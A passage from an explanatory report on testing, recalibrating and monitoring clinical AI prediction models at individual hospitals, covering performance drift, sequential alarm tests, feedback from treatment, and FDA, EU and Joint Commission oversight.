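Local data also reflect local habits. The PERISCOPE study counted a patient as infected if, among other things, doctors gave antibiotics for more than 72 hours. At a hospital that prescribes too many antibiotics, a retrained model would learn to predict overprescribing and would appear accurate. Recalibration can also hide poor care. If worse care causes more deaths than the original model predicts, updating the intercept brings the O:E ratio back to 1 and removes the discrepancy that might have led someone to investigate. Before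 adjusting a model, the hospital should look for the cause of the discrepancy and record the original result.

### Retesting and deciding

After any adjustment, the hospital needs to test the model on patients whose data were not used to make the adjustment. If it tests a model recalibrated with the formula above on the same patients, the slope will be exactly 1 and the intercept exactly 0, however the model performs on later patients. To avoid reusing the same patients, the PERISCOPE team tested on data from later years, and the Toronto team ran a second silent trial.

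A hospital can choose to use a model for only some patients. In Leiden, PERISCOPE was no more useful than treating all patients alike in emergency surgery (c-statistic 0.66) or for patients who already had an infection (0.68). A hospital with such results could use the model for planned operations only. If the interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable performance, the reasonable choice is to continue the silent run.

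### Whether local testing should replace external validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that every hospital should test a model before using it and repeat the test regularly. They describe much the same sequence of testing on past data, running the model in silent mode and tuning it. In their view, external validation has in practice become the final test of a model, although researchers often choose external data because they are available rather than because they resemble the sites where the model will run.

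Their strongest argument concerns models whose inputs depend on how a hospital works. They write that if a readmission model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. They also cite Epic's plan to tune its sepsis model to each hospital.

Part of the dispute is about words. A test at a new hospital is external validation in the usual sense, because the data come from another place. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, offer a clearer term for what matters, which is estimating a model's performance in its intended population and setting. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* allows that a model may not need immediate external validation if its developers used a large dataset that represents the intended patients and tested the model properly. *From bedside to bench* (2026) calls external validation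 essential for any tool meant for use outside the place that developed it. These positions are compatible, since a hospital that builds a model for itself needs different evidence from a company that sells one to hundreds of hospitals.

A hospital that tests a model in silent mode cannot learn how doctors will respond to it, because they do not see the outputs. It can find out only after the model goes live, or in a trial that compares patients treated with and without it. Youssef and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that local validation can take account of how differently doctors respond to a model.

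More seriously, a buyer needs outside results to decide which models to try. A hospital choosing among ten sepsis models can test them all on the same labelled patients, but it has to connect each one to its systems. If the sample is small and the hospital picks the model with the best score, that score will probably be too high. Results from other hospitals reduce the list to one or two candidates. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024), which supports recurring local validation, accordingly keeps at least one external test as the first step of its procedure.

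Small hospitals have the most trouble with the proposal. A hospital that sees 1,000 suitable patients a year, 5% of them with the disease, needs almost five years to collect 246 cases, and by then its patients and equipment may have changed. It may also have no staff to do the testing. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) cites a survey in which 61% of US hospitals that use predictive models tested the models' accuracy locally, with lower rates among rural hospitals. Hellmeier and colleagues concede that their procedure works only if the hospital can get the true outcomes with reasonable effort, ideally automatically.

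Results from other sites can make up for some of the missing cases. In the earlier ten-site example, the expected c-statistic at the next site was 0.80, with a standard deviation of about 0.043. Suppose a small hospital measures 0.70 on its own patients, with a standard error of 0.05. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives 0.76, with a margin of error of about 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the local result alone. The calculation assumes that the hospital resembles the ten sites, so an unusual hospital should give their results less weight.

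Hospitals can also share the work. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* (2025) suggests that clinics without the resources for a full test should work with institutions that have similar equipment. In *FAIVOR*, Slob, Akhmad and colleagues (2025) are developing a tool that downloads a packaged model and tests it inside the hospital, so patient data never leave. So far it handles only models that use tabular data, not images. For silent runs, *DEPLOYR* describes software that connects models to a live record system. Its developers tried it with 12 models that predict laboratory results.

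Such tools make the measurements cheaper, but they do not let a hospital repair a commercial model that fails. As Hellmeier and colleagues point out, a hospital can test a model on its own and stop using it, but only the manufacturer has the technical access and the regulatory responsibility to retrain it. Before buying a model, a hospital should therefore settle whether the manufacturer will adjust it and who will pay for testing it again.

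## When and how to repeat an assessment

A local test measures how one version of a model performs with certain equipment on patients from one period. Van Calster and colleagues write that every prediction model has an expiry date, though usually nobody states it. Sometimes the date is easy to identify, such as the day the hospital replaced a scanner or installed an update. It is harder to identify when patients and care change gradually.

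### Changes that end an assessment

*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026) recommends reassessing a model after it is retrained or its threshold or input mapping changes. For models that analyze tissue slides, *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) adds changes in scanner, staining, workflow and software. It recommends first assessing the likely impact of a change and repeating the validation only if that impact warrants it.

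The following table combines material from these sources, the drift studies below and the methods in earlier sections. No single source contains the whole scheme.

| Change | What lapses | Smallest test that restores it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All performance figures, at every site | The developer reruns a fixed test set, and each site reruns its own stored, labelled cases |
| New alert threshold | Sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and number of alerts, but not the c-statistic or calibration | Recalculation from stored scores and labels |
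| New scanner, analyser or data feed | All figures that relied on the old inputs | The same cases through the old and new equipment, with new labels if the outputs differ |
| New patient population | The mix of cases, and possibly the failure rate for each kind of case | Reweighting of earlier results, checked on a labelled sample from the new population |
| New use | The pass mark and threshold, and also the labels if the model must predict something else or predict it earlier | A new pass mark, with new labels only if the outcome or timing differs |
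| New outcome definition | Every figure that compares outputs with labels | New labels for a random sample of stored cases |
| Time alone | Usually calibration first, sometimes discrimination | A recent labelled sample large enough to estimate the O:E ratio |

The equipment test may not need labels. If a model's outputs differ on a share d of cases after the change, its error rate can have risen or fallen by at most d. If 300 cases all produce the same flag with the old and the new data feed, then by the formula for failure-free trials, d is below 1% with 95% confidence, so the error rate has changed by less than one percentage point. This is weaker evidence about sensitivity, because if 2% of patients have the disease, different outputs for 1% of patients could affect half of those who have it.

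*AEGIS* (2026) describes software that tests each new version of a sepsis model on the same 4,067 held-out patients. It rejects versions with a sensitivity below 65% and refers those between 65% and 66% for clinical review. Even if all 4,067 patients had sepsis, the margin of error would be 1.5 percentage points, so chance could easily move a version across both limits. A fixed test set also doesn't reflect changes in a hospital's own patients. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of the second Epic Sepsis Model, described earlier, by using live data from each health system.

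Changes to a label's definition are easy to overlook because its name stays the same. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* (2026) notes that a new general definition of sepsis appeared in 2016 and the first consensus criteria specifically for children in 2024. A difference in results between a 2015 test and a 2025 test of the same model could come entirely from the changed definitions.

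### How performance drifts

EuroSCORE's predicted mortality for heart surgery rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between 2001 and 2011, while observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Predictions rose because patients became older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Better anaesthesia and care may have made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients and kept more of them alive. A single correction would not have lasted. If a hospital had multiplied every risk by 0.73 in 2001 to match observed deaths, the corrected model would have predicted 5.6% mortality in 2011, twice the observed rate.

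The kidney-injury models from US veterans' hospitals, mentioned earlier, also overestimated risk by a growing amount between 2003 and 2012, although their c-statistic stayed near 0.75. This was true of both the logistic regression and neural network models. The share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period, even though patients grew older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer.

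Both studies applied models to past records. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in live use for 18 to 24 months, with no change to the models or their thresholds. All four ran in one large healthcare organisation, so the study measures drift over time, not differences between independent hospitals.

| System | c-statistic before use / first six months / later | Calibration slope before use / first six months / later |
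|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.78 | 1.01 / 0.88 / 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.86 / 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 1.02 / 0.93 / 0.85 |
| Adverse outcomes, from scans | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 0.95 / 0.89 |

For the first two systems, the calibration slope had clearly fallen within six months, while the c-statistic had hardly moved. For the system that uses scans, discrimination declined early as well. Calibration was worse in months when more inputs, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results, were missing or late, but it had little relation to changes in patients' demographics. Kopanitsa treats these as associations, not proof of cause.

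Drift can also differ between hospitals that use the same method. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained separate models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on later records. No c-statistic changed significantly from year to year. But at the community hospital, the share of cases with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. Even if the model had caught every case of sepsis, the share of alerts that were correct would have fallen from 14% to 10%. At the specialist hospital, the alert rate stayed near 13%. The researchers link the increase to longer patient records, but records also grew longer at the specialist hospital.

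A model's discrimination can decline over time. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) reports that by the time suicide-risk models built with the least durable methods were eight years old, their AUC was more than 17% lower than that of models trained on current data.

These studies do not provide a standard interval for retesting. None of the ten children's intensive-care studies in the PIC review tested a model on later years, so they give no basis for deciding when to recalibrate. A hospital can still estimate how much drift it could detect. If EuroSCORE's decline was steady, its O:E ratio fell by about 7% a year. With 100 deaths a year, the margin of error on the ratio is about 20%, so a hospital would need roughly three years to detect the decline. Hospitals that pool their results can detect a shared trend sooner, but each still has to watch for changes in its own data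 feeds.

### The same models after 34 months

The most detailed test of unchanged models over a long period comes from an old German silver mine. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to locate a person in the mine from a smartphone's magnetic sensor. Ore and minerals distort the Earth's magnetic field differently along each gallery. The networks output one of 95 classes, most of which combine a section of about 25 metres with a walking direction.

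Precision here is the share of a class's predictions that are correct, averaged over classes. The table gives medians for the same 112 combinations of training settings.

| Test data | Precision |
|---|---|
| Random part of the training recordings | 0.99 |
| A phone absent from training | 0.80 |
| A phone and a person absent from training | 0.53 |
| Recordings 34 months later, with a newer phone and the same unfamiliar person | 0.34 |

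The first figure is inflated because successive stretches of a recording can overlap by more than 99%, so a random split puts near-copies of the test cases into the training data. The last figure covers only the 42 classes the researchers could still reach, combines the effects of time and a new phone, and comes from two walks by one person.

A careless comparison would have greatly exaggerated the effect of time. For the best type of input, precision over all 95 classes fell from 0.66 to 0.19, a drop of 47 percentage points. Half of the drop came from 53 classes that were out of reach and counted as zero. Another part came from the markers, because the mine had removed them and the researchers had to reposition them from plans. Platte and colleagues conclude that real changes in the magnetic signal account for at most 23 points.

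Their rule for putting a model into use requires precision of at least five or ten times chance. With 42 classes, ten times chance is 0.24, so a model could pass even if about three in four of its location reports were wrong. That threshold seems far too low for guiding someone lost underground.

The same decline occurred in a second mine with new phones and people. The researchers trained new networks there, so the results do not show whether a model from one mine works in another. Every retrained version also needs a test. In this study, 34 of the 77 networks trained with one configuration on the same data failed completely and named the same location every time.

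### Monitoring without constant false alarms

Between full assessments, a hospital can monitor a model in five steps:

1. Take the local test result as the reference, and decide how much worse performance may become before someone must act.
2. Log the model's inputs and outputs, including missing and late values.
3. Collect true outcomes for a random sample of patients, including some whom the model did not flag.
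4. After each batch of outcomes, test whether the error rate has passed the limit.
5. After an alarm, find the cause, repair it, retest the model and restart the monitoring.

Repeating an ordinary statistical test makes a false alarm more likely. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If a hospital tests a new batch every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. If it instead tests all the data collected so far each month, the chance still grows with each test, but more slowly.

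The hospital could divide the 5% among all future tests. One common scheme leaves only 0.02% for the twelfth test, which makes real deterioration very hard to detect. Dividing the 5% also wastes information, because successive tests share most of their data.

*Sequential tests* avoid this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often the hospital looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compute an upper bound U on the error rate at the source and a lower bound Lₜ on the error rate in use after t cases. With a tolerance ε, the alarm goes off when

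$$L_t>U+\varepsilon .$$

The lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously. Their strongest bounds come from a betting argument, which a simpler test can illustrate. Let r be the highest acceptable error rate, and let Zᵢ be 1 if output i is wrong and 0 if it is right. The score after t cases is

$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda(Z_i-r)\big),$$

where λ is the size of the bet that the error rate exceeds r. As long as the error rate is at most r, the score does not grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 5%.

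With r = 15% and λ = 0.78, each wrong output multiplies the score by 1.67 and each right one by 0.88. If the true error rate is 25%, the score reaches 20 after about 90 labelled cases. If the true error rate is 20%, reaching that score takes about 330 cases, even with the best bet size for that rate.

A long period of good performance can delay the alarm. After 500 cases with an error rate of 12%, the score is so small that detecting a jump to 25% takes about 810 further cases. Starting a new test at every case and raising the alarm when any test reaches the limit fixes this. For the betting test, resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1 has the same effect. CUSUM charts, which *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) lists among the methods for monitoring clinical AI, also work this way.

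Restarting changes the guarantee, so that a limit of 20 ensures only that false alarms are at least 20 cases apart on average. To keep them at least 10,000 cases apart on average, the hospital needs a limit of 10,000, and detecting an error rate of 25% then takes about 270 cases. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method, which builds its intervals backwards from the newest case. The more a shift increases the model's loss, the sooner this method detects it on average.

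### Input alarms and performance alarms

The tests above need labels, which may arrive late. Among Kopanitsa's four systems, the usual delay was shortest for deterioration on the wards (one to three days) and longest for outpatient diagnoses (two to eight weeks). Monitoring the inputs can raise an alarm the same day, but a change in inputs may be harmless.

Podkopaev and Ramdas used handwritten digits to show that a change in the inputs doesn't always harm a model. They distorted the images in several ways, each of which an alarm on the inputs should detect. Only moving the digit within the image consistently harmed the model, although to a human eye it looked like the mildest change. A model can also get worse without any change in the inputs. If a site adopts a stricter definition of a disease, for example, the correct labels change but the inputs don't, so neither an input alarm nor a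 label-free estimate can detect the problem.

An input alarm is therefore a reason to check the data feed, run a label-free estimate or label more cases. Retraining the model at this stage could build a temporary data fault into the next version. If a performance alarm goes off while the inputs look normal, the hospital should first check for changes in definitions or treatment.

An input alarm should usually compare new data with past data from the same site. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulated drift in a model's outputs at four sites, each with its own monitor. Monitors that used their own site's past data scored up to 10.3% better than one central monitor on a measure of drift detection that accounts for both missed drifts and false alarms.

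### Separating a changed population from a data fault

An input alarm can correctly detect a change in the data without identifying its cause. Suppose a music-streaming service uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and more customers suddenly have no recorded listening. If they have stopped listening, more of them will leave. But the software may instead have failed to match customers to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, even though their behaviour has not changed.

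*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters whether a shift in the inputs reflects a real change or a data fault. When customers really listened less, reweighting old labelled cases to resemble the new inputs estimated the model's F1-score (a measure between 0 and 1 that combines precision and sensitivity) with an average error of 0.01. When the data matching failed, the error was 0.16. A method that assumed a data fault had an error of 0.41 when customers really listened less and 0.05 when the matching failed.

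Their own method reproduces both kinds of change on old cases with known outcomes:

1. Record how the software produced each input, such as whether a value was missing, whether two tables matched and how old the data were.
2. Compare these records with those from the reference period to find the faults.
3. Introduce the same faults into the reference data. If age is now missing for 60% of customers, delete it for 60% of the reference customers and fill the gaps as the live software does.
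4. Weight the reference customers to match the current population, using only variables that the faults did not affect.
5. Run the model on the altered data and compare its outputs with the known outcomes.
6. Undo one fault and repeat the calculation, which estimates how much its repair would help.

In the earlier example of a blood-pressure monitor that reads ten points high, the assessor would add ten points to the reference patients' readings and leave their outcomes unchanged.

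Leest and colleagues tested the method by adding faults to real datasets. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when values were missing.

| Data | Assuming no change | Reweighting alone | Both changes reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve public prediction tasks | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Customers leaving the music service | 13.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

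The method did not win everywhere. For the F1-score on loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change was slightly more accurate.

In a simulated twelve-week run for the music service, the most visible fault was not always the most important. In week 6, a failed match affected many customers, but repairing it would hardly have helped, while correcting a faulty payment category would have helped most. In week 8, performance fell sharply as the rate at which customers left nearly doubled, and the method missed the decline. The decline was not caused by the faults and did not show up in the unaffected variables. Real outcomes would have revealed it, but they were available only after 37 days.

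The researchers planted all of the faults, and in the main experiments the method had information about which ones were present. A hospital would have to find faults in its own logs and would miss any changes that left no trace there. Singh and colleagues give a medical example of such a search. A model that predicts readmission performed worse for a subgroup after moving to another hospital, apparently because the patients differed. Once they corrected how the software extracted one input, the drop was no longer statistically significant.

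### When a warning prevents the event

Monitoring can give wrong results even when data feeds are perfect and outcomes are recorded promptly, because treatment prompted by a warning changes them. If staff prevent the event, the warning counts as a false alarm.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900. Staff treat everyone the model flags.

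| | No effect of treatment | Treatment prevents half of the events | Treatment prevents 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 | 28 |
| Flagged patients among them | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 29% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 47% | 24% | 5% |

The model is the same in every column, but it appears to perform worst where it helps patients most. A sequential test would correctly detect the change in recorded errors, but the hospital would be wrong to withdraw the model. Retraining on these records could be even worse, because the new version would learn that patients like those in the flagged group are at low risk and might stop flagging them.

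ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes simulations in which using a model to predict death or acute kidney injury could impair both its own later performance and that of other models. The simulations used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions.

This effect may explain part of the drift that Kopanitsa found. Calibration declined most in the systems for deterioration and sepsis, which gave ward teams a list of patients or sent them alerts. If staff prevented events mainly among patients with high predicted risk, the calibration slope would fall below 1, as it did. Kopanitsa acknowledges the problem in general, but the study cannot distinguish successful treatment from a real loss of accuracy.

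The most direct remedy is to hide the model's output for a random group of patients and measure performance in that group, but those patients lose any benefit from the model. As in the earlier calculation, estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within five points takes 246 patients with the event. If treatment after a flag prevents half of the events, hiding the outputs would lead to about 98 events that staff could have prevented. A margin of ten points would reduce this to about 25. Such a group is easiest to justify when the model is new and nobody knows whether acting on its output helps, and much harder to justify once the benefit is clear. While the benefit is unknown, a randomised trial can measure both the model's performance and the effect of acting on its output.

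If trials have measured the effect of treatment, the hospital can estimate how many events staff prevented. Assuming treatment halves the number of events, the 40 events among flagged patients in the middle column would have been 80 without treatment, which brings the sensitivity back to 80%. This result depends on treatment working as well at this hospital as it did in the trials. If the assumed reduction were 30% instead of 50%, the same records would give a sensitivity of 74%.

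Some hospitals could instead use flagged patients who received no treatment, weighted to represent all flagged patients. This requires good records of why staff treated some patients and not others. Doctors tend not to treat patients who look well, so if the records omit what the doctors saw, the estimate of untreated risk will be too low. The method cannot work if staff treat every flagged patient.

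Kopanitsa recommends monitoring missing inputs, delays and changes in the model's scores for early warning, then using outcomes for confirmation. These early checks take few resources and withhold nothing from patients, but they show whether the data feed is intact, not whether the predictions are right. A hospital that relies on them still needs one of the other remedies to determine how accurate the model would be if nobody acted on its warnings.

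## Certification of medical AI and what it says about a given hospital

A hospital that cannot run its own tests may rely on a certificate. Regulators in the United States and Europe examine the model and the evidence its maker submits. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, examines the organisation that uses the model. But results at a hospital depend on how a specific version of the model works with that hospital's equipment and patients. No regulator routinely checks how an AI model performs at each hospital, although a US rule has long required such a check for laboratory tests.

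### What the FDA examines before sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in intended use, technology and tested performance. Novel devices of low or moderate risk go through the de novo procedure. High-risk devices generally need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence from the maker.

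A 510(k) clearance means that the FDA accepted the maker's comparison with an earlier device for a stated use, but it does not establish how sensitive the model is in patients like those at a given hospital.

Many models never go through FDA review. Congress excluded software for administration and record-keeping, and some software that gives doctors recommendations if they can review the basis for the advice themselves. AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* adds that many makers of record systems left out analytical features to avoid review. The lack of FDA clearance therefore doesn't show that a model failed a test.

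The FDA's most specific advice on test sites is in its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data. It describes a single site as generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

Even if the four hospitals are exchangeable, the chance that the fourth does worse than the other three can be as high as one in four, by the ranking argument described earlier.

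The draft's advice on labelling may help a buyer more. The FDA wants makers to report performance with confidence intervals, broken down by patient group, site and data collection equipment. A hospital could weight those results by its own mix of cases. The FDA also asks for instructions on checking that input data are compatible. In its example, a hospital and a maker both have a field called "sex", but one records sex at birth and the other records what patients report.

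None of this binds makers yet. MedTech Dive reported that the document was on the FDA's second-tier list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027.

### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer that changes an authorised device may need to make a new submission to the FDA. It can avoid this for foreseeable changes by including a *predetermined change control plan* in its original submission. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, which summarises the final guidance of August 2025, the plan describes the changes, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use, and any departure from the plan requires a new submission.

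A plan can cover adaptations for individual sites as well as changes to every copy of the device. Makers have to specify which they intend, according to Healthcare Dive, and the label should warn users that performance may change.

Suppose a manufacturer's plan allows it to recalibrate the model at each hospital after 200 local events and keep the new version only if the O:E ratio in later patients is between 0.8 and 1.25. The FDA would review and approve this general method once, but each hospital would have to supply the events and the later patients. The model could pass at one hospital and fail at another.

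### What authorised devices were tested on

Several research teams have counted the tests described in public records. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the first widely cited count, found evidence of testing at more than one site for only 37 of 130 devices. Of the 41 devices with a stated number of sites, four were tested at one site and eight at two.

Three later reviews cover many more devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's whole public list. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) focused on imaging. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for registered trials.

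| Review | Devices and end date | What the public records show |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 130, December 2020 | Only retrospective studies for 126 |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, August 2024 | A clinical performance study for 505, prospective for 53 |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717 in radiology, June 2024 | Clinical testing for 208, prospective testing for 33, testing with a human operator for 56 |
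| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, December 2025 | A registered trial for 34, patient outcomes for 3 |

These figures come from public documents, and makers may have done tests that the documents leave out. Of the 505 studies that Windecker and colleagues counted, 259 have no design on record. Of the remaining 246, 53 (22%) were prospective.

The lowest count depends heavily on the search method. Abulibdeh and colleagues identified trials from registration numbers on the FDA's summary pages, so they would miss any trial that a page did not cite. They found a registered trial for only three radiology devices, whereas Sivakumar and colleagues found prospective testing for 33 in a smaller set. Abulibdeh and colleagues' headline also concerns whether devices improve patients' health, and a model can be accurate at a hospital without doing so.

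*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a finding that makers were 2.8 times as likely to recall devices authorised without clinical validation as those authorised with it. Counts from Windecker and colleagues give a similar ratio. Makers had recalled 17 of the 218 devices whose records stated that there was no clinical study (7.8%), compared with 13 of the 505 that had one (2.6%).

However, recalls were also much more common for devices that included hardware (29 of 239, or 12%) than for software alone (14 of 664, or 2%). If makers of hardware were less likely to report a study, the type of device could explain part of the difference.

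A hospital considering a purchase can still use these records to compare the test sites with its own, if the summary names them. If it doesn't, the hospital should ask the maker for the results from each site, because clearance alone does not show that anyone has measured how much performance varies between sites.

### Evidence after authorisation

The FDA acknowledges that evidence from before sale has limits. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) states that many AI devices undergo mainly retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency asked hospitals and manufacturers what they measure after installation, where the data come from and what triggers a closer look, but the request proposed no new duties. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress separately told the FDA to report whether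 it needs new legal powers to oversee performance after deployment.

In November 2026 ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, said it had an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure AI devices in hospitals over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI's network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI.

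Staff may file an incident report when a model stops working, but they are unlikely to notice that it now misses 30% of cases instead of 20%. Detecting that change requires measuring outcomes for patients the model did not flag. The framework will be most useful to other hospitals if it collects these outcomes using the same definition at every site.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative medical devices, which produce text or images. The paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is explicitly neither draft nor final guidance. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA would assess the finished device as its maker configures it for real use, not just the underlying general model. Makers would first benchmark abilities such as recognising emergencies, staying within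 the intended use and answering consistently when users rephrase a question. They would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions.

This confirmation could come from shadow deployment, the silent mode described earlier. Evidence gathered this way before sale would cover only the hospitals that the maker had recruited.

The developer of the underlying model could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about it. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), this would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective.

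The number of generative devices the FDA has authorised depends on the definition. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that there appeared to be none. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc, a device with a language-model function, in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, which may be why the Congressional Research Service did not count it.

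The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers obtain clearance, strongly supports this because a premarket study covers only one version and one test population. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) cautions that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade for other devices and may need new powers to enforce the monitoring.

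Accepting less evidence before sale makes sense only if someone collects true outcomes afterward. The maker can monitor inputs and outputs remotely, but usually only the hospital knows which patients turned out to be ill. Without the hospital's help, regulators would get little evidence after sale to make up for what they did not require before it. The first hospitals to use a device would also bear more of the risk.

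### European duties for makers and users

In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment requires review by a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has designated. The notified body examines the maker's clinical evidence and quality system, and the maker must keep collecting evidence after the device goes on sale. A hospital that uses a marked device as intended has no general duty under the regulation to measure the device's accuracy locally.

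The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need this review. Makers must use data that suit where and how the system is meant to be used, and must state its accuracy in the instructions. Hospitals must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report serious problems. They must also ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose.

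The duty on input data comes closest to a check of the installation, but it covers only the inputs. A hospital could meet it and still define the disease more strictly than the maker does, and the published error rates would then not apply there.

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and has required organisations to give staff adequate knowledge of AI since February 2025. As adopted, it applied the high-risk duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. On either date, hospitals and manufacturers do not yet have to meet these duties in December 2026, so AI in medical devices is still regulated mainly by the Medical Device Regulation.

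Researchers cannot easily repeat the American counts for Europe because, as Windecker and colleagues point out, the EU has no dedicated public list of AI devices with a CE mark. Sivakumar and colleagues note that manufacturers may monitor AI devices with systems they already had for devices without AI, and these systems may not be designed to detect a change in one hospital's patients.

### Certifying the hospital

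In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of health systems and technology companies, published guidance for hospitals that use AI. CHAI (2025) describes the guidance as high-level recommendations that include "appropriate local validation", which each organisation should interpret flexibly. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in 2026. The trade magazine 24x7 lists the certification's five areas as governance, data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and staff training and transparency.

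The certification does not cover individual AI products, and according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it does not assess whether a particular use is appropriate. If two certified hospitals test the same model by the same sound procedure and it passes at only one, both rightly keep their certificates, because each has learned whether the model is reliable at its own site.

The certificate is evidence to patients and insurers that the hospital has a process for detecting a bad model. Under flexible guidance, each hospital sets its own sample size and pass mark, so the certificate alone cannot show how demanding the local test was. The test report is more useful to another hospital considering that model because it gives the sample size, definition of the disease and results.

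The best-known figures on local testing come from a 2023 survey, which Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% for bias. This implies that about 40% of all US hospitals used models and had tested their accuracy locally.

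Hospitals with more money and those that built their own models were more likely to have done so. The hospitals reported this themselves, and a "yes" could mean anything from a quick check to a full validation. The survey also predates the guidance and the certification, so it cannot show whether either has changed practice.

### The rule for laboratory tests

US clinical laboratories have for decades followed stricter rules on what the maker of a test must show and what each laboratory must check. Under federal rules based on the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, the maker establishes how well the test performs. Before a laboratory reports patients' results from an unmodified FDA-authorised test, it must show that it can match the maker's figures for accuracy, precision and the range of values the test can report. It must also check that the maker's normal ranges suit its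 own patients.

Laboratories that modify a test or build their own must establish its performance themselves. For the simplest tests, classified as *waived*, laboratories generally need only follow the manufacturer's instructions.

Each duty has a possible counterpart for AI:

| Laboratory's duty | Counterpart for a hospital using AI | Who supplies the true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Match the maker's accuracy and precision | Run the maker's reference cases through the hospital's own systems | The maker |
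| Check that normal ranges suit local patients | Check calibration and the alert threshold | The hospital |
| Run regular quality controls | Repeat the reference cases and watch for missing inputs | The maker |
| Analyse samples from an outside testing programme | Run hidden test cases from an independent body | The independent body |

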